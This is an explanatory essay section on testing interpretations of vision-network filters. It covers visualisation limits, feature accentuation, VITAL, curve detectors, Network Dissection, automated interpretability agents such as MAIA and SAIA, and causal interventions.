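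Top images pass this test automatically because they are photographs, but passing doesn't prove that a picture is a good explanation. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained only on photographs of cows on grass, in which one unit detects grass. A realistic visualisation of a cow on grass would produce the right activations and still mislead a viewer about the unit. They also showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

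### What the theorem assumes and proves

Geirhos and colleagues prove that maximising a response can't guarantee a correct reading, even with a better search method. They generously assume that the viewer knows exactly which images produce the highest and lowest responses, and what those responses are. The viewer then has to use this information to predict the response to any other image.

Two filters can have the same extreme images but respond differently to images in between. This can happen even with a single-pixel image whose brightness ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose one filter outputs 0 up to a brightness of 0.5 and then rises steadily to 10, while another rises steadily to 10 by a brightness of 0.5 and stays there. Both output 0 for black and 10 for white, but at a brightness of 0.5 the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 10. A viewer who sees only the extreme images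 has no way to tell the filters apart, so any prediction for that brightness will be off by at least 5 for one of them. Always guessing 5 without looking at the images would do no worse.

The theorem extends this to broad families of functions, including all those a neural network can compute. For any function in such a family, however the viewer interprets the two images, the family contains another function with the same extremes for which some prediction is wrong by at least half the range. A second theorem shows that the viewer can't be sure whether the response to a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This cruder prediction becomes possible if the viewer knows that the response changes slowly enough with the image. Responses in robust networks tend to change more slowly than in ordinary ones, so the theory gives some reason to trust their pictures more.

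These are worst-case results. They don't show how often people misread the filters of a trained network, and they are compatible with Borowski and colleagues' finding that people predict responses from synthetic visualisations better than chance. They also don't show that photographs are more reliable, because two filters can respond alike to ten top images and differently to the next photograph. Geirhos and colleagues note that their argument extends to top images. It also applies to a handful of amplified photographs, which show how the filter responds to images close to each original but not to most other images.

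In a related experiment, they started the search from photographs, amplifying the response of each of 84 Inception V1 units in its 20 top images. Units whose gradient changed direction less during the first steps tended to be the ones whose responses people had predicted more accurately in an earlier study (a correlation of −0.36 between turning and accuracy). This fits the idea that simpler functions are easier to read. The evidence is preliminary because the correlation weakened over all 512 steps, and a second measure of the search's straightness was unrelated to accuracy.

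### Path similarity for amplified photographs

In *Feature Accentuation*, Hamblin and colleagues reply with a similar measurement for images that start from a photograph. They took the 1,751 correctly classified validation photographs from 50 random ImageNet classes and amplified the class score in each. At each layer, they then computed the Pearson correlation between the activations of each amplified image and those of the other photographs in its class. They left out the image's own starting photograph, since an image made from it would be similar anyway.

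Conventional synthetic visualisations again had low path similarity through most of the network. Amplified photographs had high similarity, and on average they correlated with photographs of the class more strongly than those photographs did with each other. Hamblin and colleagues call such images "super-natural".

The result depends on λ, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original photograph, which was tested at 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Without the penalty, the amplified images drifted towards the paths of synthetic visualisations. A strong penalty gave excellent similarity in early layers but lower similarity in later ones, and an intermediate value worked best overall. Changing the layer where the penalty was measured made little difference.

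As λ increased, the activations also became more similar to those of the starting photograph, so the λ that best matched the class differed from the one that stayed closest to the photograph. Hamblin and colleagues acknowledge that the amplified images can follow paths found in other images instead of the original's. This is acceptable for depicting the class, but not for explaining why the network responded to one particular photograph.

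### Exaggeration can raise the similarity

A simple model shows why an amplified image can score higher than a photograph without being more faithful. Suppose the activations for each photograph are the sum of a part shared by the whole class and a part peculiar to that photograph. The two parts are unrelated and vary equally strongly across the layer. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.50, because they share half of their variation. Amplification multiplies the shared part of one photograph and may also add a foreign part that no photograph contains:

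| Image compared with another photograph of the class | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 0.50 |
| Shared part doubled | 0.63 |
| Shared part tripled | 0.67 |
| Shared part tripled, with a foreign part twice as strong as the original shared part | 0.57 |

The second and third rows correlate better with other photographs because they exaggerate the shared part, which then outweighs what was peculiar to the original. The last row also scores higher than an unaltered photograph, even though it contains a pattern that photographs never produce. A "super-natural" score therefore does not rule out such patterns, although the measurement was supposed to do so.

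Pearson correlation also doesn't measure the overall strength of activations. Activations of 10, 20 and 30 correlate perfectly with activations of 1, 2 and 3, so a high score doesn't mean that an amplified image stays within the range of ordinary photographs. A filter may depend on only a few of a layer's channels. If amplification changes mainly those channels, the layer's activations as a whole can remain highly correlated with those for the photograph even though the filter is responding to a different pattern.

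The class average can contain misleading patterns. Most drakes in ImageNet appear on water. If amplifying "drake" in a photograph of a duck on grass added ripples, the activations would probably become more like those of other drake photographs. This would raise the path similarity, even though the ripples had nothing to do with why the network recognised this duck.

Neither study measured path similarity for intermediate filters. Geirhos and colleagues tested class units in the last layer, and all of Hamblin and colleagues' 1,751 images amplified a class score. Hamblin and colleagues also ran an experiment with people that used channels from inside the network, but they didn't measure which path those images took, and they set λ to 0.1, a value they hadn't included in the path test. The class results therefore aren't direct evidence of path similarity for the images in that experiment.

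The test is also harder to set up for a filter than for a class. A class has labelled photographs, but a filter has only its top images, which may show several unrelated things. Yosinski and colleagues' channel 2, for example, responds to both dog faces and flowers. An amplified photograph of a flower should produce activations like those of other flowers, but averaging over all the top images would compare it mostly with dogs. A low score could then mean that the channel is polysemantic, rather than that the amplified image activates it in a different way from ordinary photographs.

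### Removing the channels that the photograph relied on

Correlations can't show which channels a response needs. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) tests this by switching channels off. It studies attribution masks, which reveal parts of a photograph and replace the rest, but it addresses the same problem, which is that an optimised image can reach a high score in a way the original did not.

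They optimise a series of masks so that the network assigns a high probability to the right class even when much of the photograph is missing. They then return to the complete photograph and look for the channels that support its classification. In the last block before the classifier, they set one channel after another to zero, each time choosing the one that lowers the class probability most, until the probability falls below half its original value. Finally they switch off the same channels for the masked images and compute

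ρ = score with the channels switched off / score with all channels

If the average class probability over the masked images falls from 0.90 to 0.72, ρ is 0.8. Zhang and McMillan report ρ values of about 0.79 to 0.82 in convolutional networks for masks optimised without further restrictions. The channels whose removal at least halved the probability for the complete photograph had little effect on the probability for the masked versions.

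The paper calls this pathway rerouting. A high ρ doesn't fully prove it, because the procedure stops once the photograph's probability has halved. Other channels that the network used for the photograph remain active, and the optimisation may have strengthened those. However, the paper reports consistent results with other stopping points, so those channels are less likely to be the full explanation.

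Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, changes the gradient in every layer during the search. Suppose a cell's activation is 3 for the photograph and 4 for the altered image. The stricter version blocks changes that would raise it further but allows changes that bring it back towards 3. This suits masks, but it would work against feature augmentation, whose purpose is to raise activations. A looser version blocks increases only in cells that were inactive for the original photograph. They developed it for masks, but in amplification it might let the search strengthen a faint pattern while preventing it from adding a school bus to an iguana.

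*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) provides some evidence from inside a network. Its method learns one direction that detects each concept and another that describes how the concept changes a layer's activations. The two can differ, as in the earlier two-channel example, where A − B detects wheels but a wheel changes only A. To check the second direction, the researchers collect images that contain a concept, amplify the detector's response where the concept appears, and record how the activations change.

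About 90% of the learned directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this movement, an angle of less than about 45 degrees. Unrelated directions in a layer with hundreds of channels would usually be close to 90 degrees apart, so amplification and the learned directions agree fairly well. But the paper uses amplification to check the directions and doesn't test amplification itself. The comparison also covers only one layer, so it can't show whether the activations in earlier layers were unusual.

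### VITAL replaces maximisation with matching

Görgün and colleagues' method, VITAL, starts from a random image and adjusts it until the activations in several layers have the same distribution as those for a set of reference photographs. It avoids extreme responses because it matches this distribution instead of maximising the filter. For a class, the references are 50 random training photographs. For an intermediate filter, they are the 50 patches of photographs that activate it most strongly, with at most one from each photograph.

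The method sorts the activations of each channel before comparing them. Suppose a channel has four cells, with the values 2, 4, 3 and 1 for the generated image and 0, 0, 1 and 5 for the reference. The highest generated value, 4, is compared with 5, the next highest, 3, with 1, and the other two with 0. The average squared difference is (1 + 4 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2.5, and gradient descent changes the image to reduce it. If there are several references, the method first averages their sorted values.

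Comparing a channel's sorted values discourages the repetitive patterns typical of activation maximisation. For example, an image full of birds' heads would give a head-detecting channel too many high values. But sorting discards the values' positions, so the comparison doesn't directly require an object's parts to be in the right places. The published failures include a distorted Persian cat and complex scenes such as an ambulance.

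The top patches for a filter also contain things that the filter ignores. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the filter's response. In one example, a filter detects ears, while a channel in an earlier layer responds strongly to the background. The relevance scores for the background are low, so the generated image doesn't have to reproduce it. The result can be no more reliable than these scores, and the attribution method that produces them can be wrong.

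The evaluation of the class images covers five networks. For ResNet-50, it compares VITAL with Olah and colleagues' method, MACO, and DeepInversion, an older method that combines the class score with statistics of the activations:

| Images | ResNet-50 chooses the intended class | FID (lower is better) | CLIP chooses the intended class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | – | – | 69.1% |
| Olah and colleagues' method | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
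| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |

FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how far the activations of generated images are from those of photographs in a late layer of a network. CLIP is a separate model, so the last column shows whether the images remain recognisable outside the network that produced them. VITAL's images score almost as well as photographs in that column. The low figures for MACO are surprising, since other classifiers recognised most of the MACO images that Fel and colleagues tested. Network and settings evidently affect such comparisons greatly.

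For 90 intermediate filters in ResNet-50, the researchers compared the responses to generated images with those to the 50 photographs that activate each filter most strongly. A score of 0.5 means a generated image is as likely as a photograph to produce the stronger response. VITAL scored 0.56, Olah and colleagues' method 0.31 and MACO 0.26. These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Borowski and colleagues, whose synthetic visualisations activated filters far more strongly than top images did. The score measures only how strongly a filter responds, not the path that led to the response.

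In a study, 58 people rated how well images matched a class name or a filter's reference patches, and described images in their own words. VITAL's images did best in all three tasks. The median similarity between the free descriptions and the correct class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. The filter ratings are less informative, because VITAL makes its images match the statistics of the same patches that participants compared them with. A close resemblance to those patches therefore doesn't show which part of them the filter uses.

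### A natural look can hide a wrong explanation

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that methods that learn what photographs look like inevitably do well on FID, because they force their images to resemble photographs. VITAL has the same advantage, although it uses reference photographs instead of a generative model. DeepInversion has a better FID than VITAL, but CLIP recognises fewer than half as many of its images, so a good FID doesn't even guarantee that an image is easy to recognise.

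An example from VITAL shows how a more natural image can be less faithful. When Görgün and colleagues visualised the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, without relevance scores, the image showed a complete mushroom. Adding relevance scores removed most of the stem and left mainly the cap and the colour of its spores. People will probably recognise the complete mushroom more easily, but if the relevance scores are right, the network hardly uses the stem, so the incomplete image more accurately shows what the network does use. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between interpretability and faithfulness, and they leave relevance scores out of their standard method for classes.

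A natural appearance still helps people name the pattern. If a filter does respond to feathers, a recognisable feather will help a viewer more than a tangle of lines. But showing that the filter depends on the pattern needs separate evidence.

Amplified photographs can be especially persuasive because most of the picture is unchanged. The fur, lighting and perspective come from the original photograph, so only the changes provide evidence about the filter. Viewers are more likely to question some changes than others. A school bus on an iguana immediately looks wrong, but extra ripples around a duck fit the scene, so a viewer may assume the filter detected ripples in the original even if it responded only to the duck.

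## How a reading of a filter can be tested

A viewer who thinks that a filter detects ripples can check by running photographs of ducks on grass and of empty lakes through the network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers often skip this step. A plausible picture makes it easy to come up with an explanation of what the network is doing, but in their view the explanation has little value until it makes a prediction that could turn out to be false. They still consider intuition essential because it suggests which hypotheses to test, but they object to studies that stop once the picture makes sense.

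In an example by Ferenc Huszár, a neuron responds to random noise that looks like television static. A search for the image that activates this neuron most may return a plain grey square. Each pixel of the noise is most likely to be close to mid-grey, so the square is the most probable image, although real static never looks like it. Someone who saw only the square would not guess that the neuron responds to static.

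### Expectations and familiar shapes

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to give it too much weight. People also tend to see familiar shapes, especially faces, in random patterns such as clouds. Both tendencies affect how people name filters.

Suppose a synthetic visualisation shows pairs of dark spots on a curly texture. Someone who has just looked at nine photographs of poodles will probably see eyes and fur, while someone who has just looked at nine photographs of winter coats may see buttons and wool. If they check their readings with more poodles or more coats, the filter may well fire on all of them, but neither person will have tried a picture that could prove their reading wrong.

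Leavitt and Morcos compare looking at visualisations to a Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in ink blots. They also warn that researchers' choices leave more room for bias. Feature augmentation involves many such choices, including the starting photograph, the number of steps and the penalty λ. Suppose a meaningless texture has a 10% chance of resembling the expected object at any one setting. A researcher who tries five independent settings then has a 41% chance of getting at least one convincing picture, and will be tempted to publish that one.

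Choosing the settings in advance prevents this. A researcher can also shuffle the amplified images of ten filters and ask someone to match them with the ten sets of top images. Guessing would produce one correct match on average. If the person does no better, the amplified images probably only seem informative to people who already know the answer.

### Three readings of a zebra filter

Suppose a filter fires on photographs of zebras standing in grass, and its heatmap is red on the animals. Amplification makes the stripes bolder, but it might do that whether the filter detects stripes or zebras. The filter could also detect any animal on grass. Four test pictures help to separate these readings:

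| Test picture | "Stripes" predicts | "Zebra" predicts | "Animal on grass" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped cloth | strong response | weak | weak |
| Zebra in grass, stripes removed | weak | unclear | strong |
| Empty field | weak | weak | weak |
| Striped cloth turned by 90 degrees | strong | weak | weak |

The "zebra" reading makes no clear prediction for the zebra without stripes, because it leaves open whether the animal's shape is enough to activate the filter. Someone who holds this reading could therefore accept either result. To make it testable, they have to choose beforehand between "anything shaped like a zebra" and "a zebra's shape with stripes".

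A strong response to the empty field could refute all three readings and would suggest that the filter detects grass, but the field can't show which of the three is right. The turned cloth tests whether "stripes" is too broad, since the filter may respond only to stripes in one direction.

Suppose the filter's peak response is about 10 on zebra photographs and 1 on random ones. The researcher decides in advance that anything above 6 is strong and anything below 3 is weak. The cloth with vertical stripes gives 8, the zebra without stripes 2, the field 0.5 and the turned cloth 1. These results count against "zebra" and "animal on grass" and narrow "stripes" to "vertical stripes". The researcher has fitted this new reading to the results, so it needs a new test, for example with railings and horizontal blinds.

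If the zebra without stripes had also given 8, none of the three readings would fit. The filter might then be polysemantic, responding to both vertical stripes and horse-like shapes.

Editing can also change more than intended. Software that removes the stripes may blur the animal's outline or alter its brightness, so a fall from 10 to 2 might have little to do with stripes. Repainting as many pixels in the grass provides a comparison. If that only lowers the response to 9, the stripes are a much more likely cause of the larger fall. Each test should also use several pictures, because a single piece of cloth may have some other feature that activates the filter.

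### The curve detectors of Inception V1

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) applied many such tests to ten filters in one early layer of Inception V1. The companion essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), lists seven lines of evidence that these filters detect curves. *Curve Detectors* separates several claims that the word "detect" can imply: that curves cause the response, that the filters respond to curves of many sizes and colours, that they have no important second function, and that together they cover every orientation.

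Activation maximisation always produced curves, even when the researchers also optimised for different kinds of image. If the filter had responded about equally to two patterns, the search would probably have produced both. The researchers acknowledge that this result reveals little about weaker responses, so they then studied photographs.

They sampled images from the whole range of one filter's responses, before the ReLU:

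| Response | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves in the preferred orientation |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, slightly turned or otherwise imperfect |
| Near zero | Mostly straight lines or no arcs, with some curves turned by about 45 degrees |
| Strongly negative | Curves turned by more than 45 degrees |

A group of unrelated images anywhere in the filter's range of positive activations would have been evidence of a second function. To check for this, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each one activated the filter. His labels matched the activations fairly well, but many images he had not classified as curves or imperfect curves also activated the filter.

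To examine these images, the researchers multiplied the previous layer's activations by the filter's weights and visualised the result. They saw faint curves and concluded that the filter had detected curves that Cammarata had missed. They may be right, but the previous layer contains many detectors for lines and simpler curves, so a picture made from its activations is likely to show lines and curves anyway. Cammarata also reported that after looking at hundreds of curves he had afterimages and could no longer tell whether faint curves were real. A fairer test would be to ask a second person to look for faint curves in a mixture of images that do and don't activate the filter.

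The filter fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. Counting all responses equally would make its behaviour on clear curves seem unimportant, so the researchers weighted each response by its size. For example, if a filter has 90 responses of 1 and 10 responses of 20, the strong ones contribute 200 of the total 290, or 69%. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the real filter's output. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images that made the filter misfire, so the claim that it has no second function depends partly on that explanation.

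The filter responded weakly or not at all to most of the images labelled as curves, because strong responses are rare. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that a strong response means a curve than that the filter responds to every curve.

Simple drawings can show whether the filter detects curves or clocks. These photographs leave that open because many of the images that activated the filter most strongly showed clocks. Drawings of curves raised its activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for the dataset, and the response was strongest when the drawing had a similar orientation and curvature to the synthetic visualisation. A clock detector should not respond so strongly to a single drawn arc.

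The filter might also have responded to any shape with edges in the right direction. The researchers tested this with drawings of angles and found that the response increased as they rounded the corner into an arc. But barely visible changes to a curve's orientation or curvature sometimes changed the response by several standard deviations. The reading "curve" predicts the general pattern of responses much better than their exact values.

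In another experiment, they rotated photographs that activated one of the ten filters. As the photographs turned, that filter gradually stopped responding and the filter for the next orientation started. There would be no reason to expect this if each filter detected a different curved object. The measurements gave less support to the claim that the ten filters cover every orientation. They showed two large gaps and some smaller ones, and Gorton later found directions in the layer that respond to the missing curves.

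### Reading the weights and rebuilding the filter

Most of these tests only measure how the filter responds to different images. *Zoom In* adds evidence from the weights that connect the curve detectors to simpler curve detectors in the layer before. The strong positive weights form the shape of the curve, so the filter responds most when small pieces of curve appear in the right places. The next layer uses the filters to detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces. The reading would have been doubtful if the large weights had come from colour detectors, for example, or had mostly fed filters for patterns without curves. Many smaller weights remain unexplained, so a rare second function is still possible.

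The group then tested their understanding of the method by rebuilding it. In *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), they set the weights of a small network by hand and showed it the same kind of drawn curves. Its responses approximated those of the original filters across a range of sizes and orientations. Very different responses would have shown that the explanation was missing something important. The hand-built version handles colours and textures less well, so the explanation covers how the filters respond to shape better than how they avoid responding to everything else.

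Drawings alone aren't enough to test a reading of a filter. When tested with drawn curves, a filter in the next layer seemed to detect curves that face upwards, but it also responded at two other angles for no obvious reason. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues therefore prefer to call it a detector for tilted circles, though they consider the choice partly a matter of judgment.

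The study of curve detectors took months, though the researchers had expected it to take a week. They say that their first impression of the filters was correct, and that a synthetic visualisation and some photographs usually reveal a filter's main function. But they studied only ten filters, which they chose themselves, and this is not enough to establish how often first impressions are right. Curves are also unusually easy to draw as test images. For a filter that seems to detect dogs' heads, *Zoom In* suggests rendering a three-dimensional model from different angles.

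### Matching filters with a list of concepts

A network has too many filters for people to spend months studying each family. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced human inspection with a calculation. They assembled a dataset of images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, spanning objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. They then measured how well each filter predicts where each concept appears.

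The program marks the places where the filter's enlarged map is above the 0.5% threshold from the opening section. It enlarges the map around the centres of the receptive fields, which avoids the offset of ordinary enlargement. It then compares the marked places M with the places L that people labelled as the concept, and divides the overlap by the total area that the two cover:

IoU = (sum of |M ∩ L| over the images) / (sum of |M ∪ L| over the images)

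IoU stands for intersection over union. The best-scoring concept becomes the filter's label if its IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose the program marks 1,000 places for the zebra filter. People labelled 800 places as "zebra" and 4,000 as "animal". The filter's places overlap with 600 of the first and 900 of the second:

| Concept | Overlap | Total area covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 600 | 1,000 + 800 − 600 = 1,200 | 0.50 |
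| Animal | 900 | 1,000 + 4,000 − 900 = 4,100 | 0.22 |

The filter gets the label "zebra", even though "animal" describes 90% of the marked places and "zebra" only 60%. Because the program marks so few places, concepts that cover small areas tend to score higher. A colour that covers more than an eighth of all the pixels would score less than 0.005/0.125 = 0.04 even if every marked pixel had that colour.

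This test is quick, and a filter can fail it for every concept. But as Bau and colleagues point out, a filter also fails if it detects something that isn't on the list of concepts. The reading "vertical stripes" can be tested only if the dataset has a label for vertical stripes. The dataset labels textures only for whole images, and the program scores a texture only on images that have such labels, so a zebra in an ordinary labelled scene adds nothing to the score for "striped".

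Bau and colleagues also asked crowd workers whether Network Dissection's labels described the regions that most strongly activated each filter in an AlexNet. They counted only filters for which workers had agreed with an earlier description written by a person. In the last convolutional layer, workers approved 71% of the program's labels and 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, they approved 82% of the human descriptions but only 37% of the program's labels, because its list of possible labels contained too few simple patterns. For example, it labeled one filter "crosswalk" that a person had described as "horizontal lines". Testing the filter on a picture of blinds, which have horizontal lines but no crosswalk, would show which description is better, but Network Dissection only uses images already in its dataset.

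### Agents that design their own experiments

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent that automates the kind of testing used in the zebra example. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, to write short programs that run experiments on a filter. It can retrieve the filter's top 15 images, generate new images from text, edit existing ones, and measure how strongly the filter responds to each. For example, it tested one unit with images of a bow tie on a pet and then on a child, and edited a picture of a horse to add antelope horns.

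To limit confirmation bias, MAIA can have a second copy of GPT-4V describe the regions that activated the filter. The second copy has no access to the earlier experiments, so its description isn't influenced by a hypothesis based on them.

The researchers scored MAIA's descriptions by how well they predicted responses to new images. For comparison, they also scored descriptions by human experts who used the same tools, and by MILAN, an older program that describes the top images without running experiments. For each of a unit's three descriptions, a language model wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for images that shouldn't, making 42 in total. Another copy of the model then read one description at a time and chose the seven prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it least. An image generator produced the pictures, and the researchers compared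 the unit's average response to the two groups.

Sharing the prompts helps expose incomplete descriptions. Suppose a filter responds to trains and dogs, but one method mentions only trains. If another method mentions dogs, the pool will contain pictures of dogs. The model may then choose one as unrelated to trains, and the filter's strong response to it will lower the first method's score. But if all three methods miss the dogs, the pool probably won't contain any, and the test won't reveal the omission.

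The researchers tested 100 units from each of three networks and collected expert descriptions for a quarter of them. MAIA's descriptions predicted strong responses better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as well as the experts'. This comparison doesn't show how accurate the descriptions are, because nobody knows the correct description of a real unit, so the researchers also built artificial units that respond to a chosen concept. According to the project page, MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), MAIA's descriptions of these units matched the correct ones as well as the experts' did. But artificial units are easier to describe, because each responds to something that has a name, and a real filter may not.

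Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA still needs human supervision because it sometimes favours its first hypothesis or draws conclusions from very few images. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes a version that labels single neurons or learned concepts. The agent is instructed to prefer small experiments with one to three prompts or edits, and to conclude after 25 rounds. This saves computation but does not solve the problem of small samples.

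### Making the agent test its conclusion

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) added a step that could show the agent's conclusion to be wrong. Their agent, SAIA, looks for attributes that influence a whole network's score for an object, though the same procedure could test a filter's response. After SAIA reaches a conclusion, another language model writes prompts for two groups of images. All the images contain the object, but only those in the first group contain the suspected attribute. If the two groups' scores don't differ enough, SAIA has to revise its conclusion.

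In one case, SAIA first concluded that a network recognised teddy bears better in educational settings. In new images, the highest scores came from bears that a child was playing with, so SAIA changed its explanation.

To evaluate a description, Li and colleagues generate ten images that should score high if it is correct and ten that should score low, then count how many score as predicted. If nine of the first group and seven of the second do, the description scores 16/20, or 0.8. They tested SAIA on 130 artificial models with a known dependence, such as a bird detector whose score falls when there is no beach. Its descriptions predicted the models' scores better after several rounds of revision, and better than descriptions from an agent like MAIA.

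SAIA uses almost the same measure to decide whether to revise its conclusion, so some improvement on it is expected. As a more independent check, a language model compared the descriptions with the correct answers. When the dependence was strong, it chose SAIA's description over those of the other methods in about 60% of comparisons, a modest advantage over the 50% that two equally good methods would each get.

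Ten further models depended on two attributes each. Five responded only when both were present, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA found both attributes in 80% of cases. The other five responded to either attribute, and SAIA found both in only 20%. The MAIA-like agent never found both in either group. These groups are small, but the difference matters for polysemantic filters, which also respond to any one of several patterns. An agent may stop searching after finding one pattern because predictions based on it succeed.

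SAIA also did worse on models with unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's expectations limited the hypotheses it generated, which would mean that automated testing can suffer from confirmation bias too.

Generated images are another source of error. An image generator prompted for a zebra without stripes may produce a horse, or a zebra with faint stripes, and the test then doesn't measure how the filter responds to a stripeless zebra. Unaltered photographs avoid this problem, but they rarely separate attributes that usually appear together. Using both kinds of image would make it harder for a wrong description to score well.

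### Changing the activation instead of the image

Editing an image shows what makes a filter respond. To find out whether the rest of the network uses that response, a researcher has to change the response itself. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) did this in two vision transformers, using directions learned by sparse autoencoders rather than single filters.

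The autoencoder represents a list of activations x as a combination of directions and rebuilds it as x̂. The researchers record the error, x − x̂. They then change the strength of one direction, rebuild the activations, add the error back and pass the result to the rest of the model. Suppose x is (5, 1) and the autoencoder rebuilds it as (4, 1), with an error of (1, 0). Setting the strength of the first direction to 0 gives (0, 1), and adding the error gives (1, 1). If the researchers didn't add the error back, the activations would change from (5, 1) to (4, 1) even when every strength stayed the same, and they couldn't tell whether a new output came from their intervention or from the autoencoder's error.

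In a photograph of a blue jay, suppressing a direction whose top images suggested blue feathers changed the predicted species to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In another experiment, suppressing a direction for sand throughout a beach scene made the model label the sandy areas as earth or water, while its labels for the rest of the picture hardly changed. The readings would have looked much weaker if the prediction had changed to an unrelated bird, or if the labels had changed everywhere.

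The blue jay result fits both "blue feathers" and "blue". Checking whether the direction responds to blue cars would help separate the two. Suppressing other directions by the same amount would show whether any disturbance of that size changes the species label. Stevens and colleagues rely mainly on examples they found by exploring the models interactively, so their results show that such predictions can succeed but not how often.

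The same kind of experiment works with a convolutional filter. A researcher can set the zebra filter's activation map to zero and see whether the network's score for "zebra" falls. Leavitt and Morcos recommend testing a more demanding prediction, that removing filters for a pattern reduces accuracy on images containing that pattern in proportion to each filter's selectivity. They also propose removing a direction spread over several filters, to test whether the network relies more on the combination than on the individual filters.

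If a prediction fails, the filter's name may still be right. Other filters may carry the same information, so the network may not need this one. Leavitt and Morcos review several studies in which filters that responded mainly to one class were no more important to the network than others. In one of their own experiments, training networks to have fewer such filters sometimes improved accuracy. A correct description of what activates a filter can therefore reveal little about how the network classifies images.

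*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that causal studies are better than other studies at stating hypotheses that could fail, but rates most of those hypotheses as only weakly or moderately falsifiable. It calls for a unit that behaves consistently, an intervention with a predictable effect, and clear criteria for success and failure. For the zebra filter, a researcher could predict that removing it will lower the average zebra score by at least 20%, and by more than removing any one of ten randomly chosen filters from the same layer does. The prediction fails if the score falls by only 5%, even if the stripes in the amplified image look convincing.
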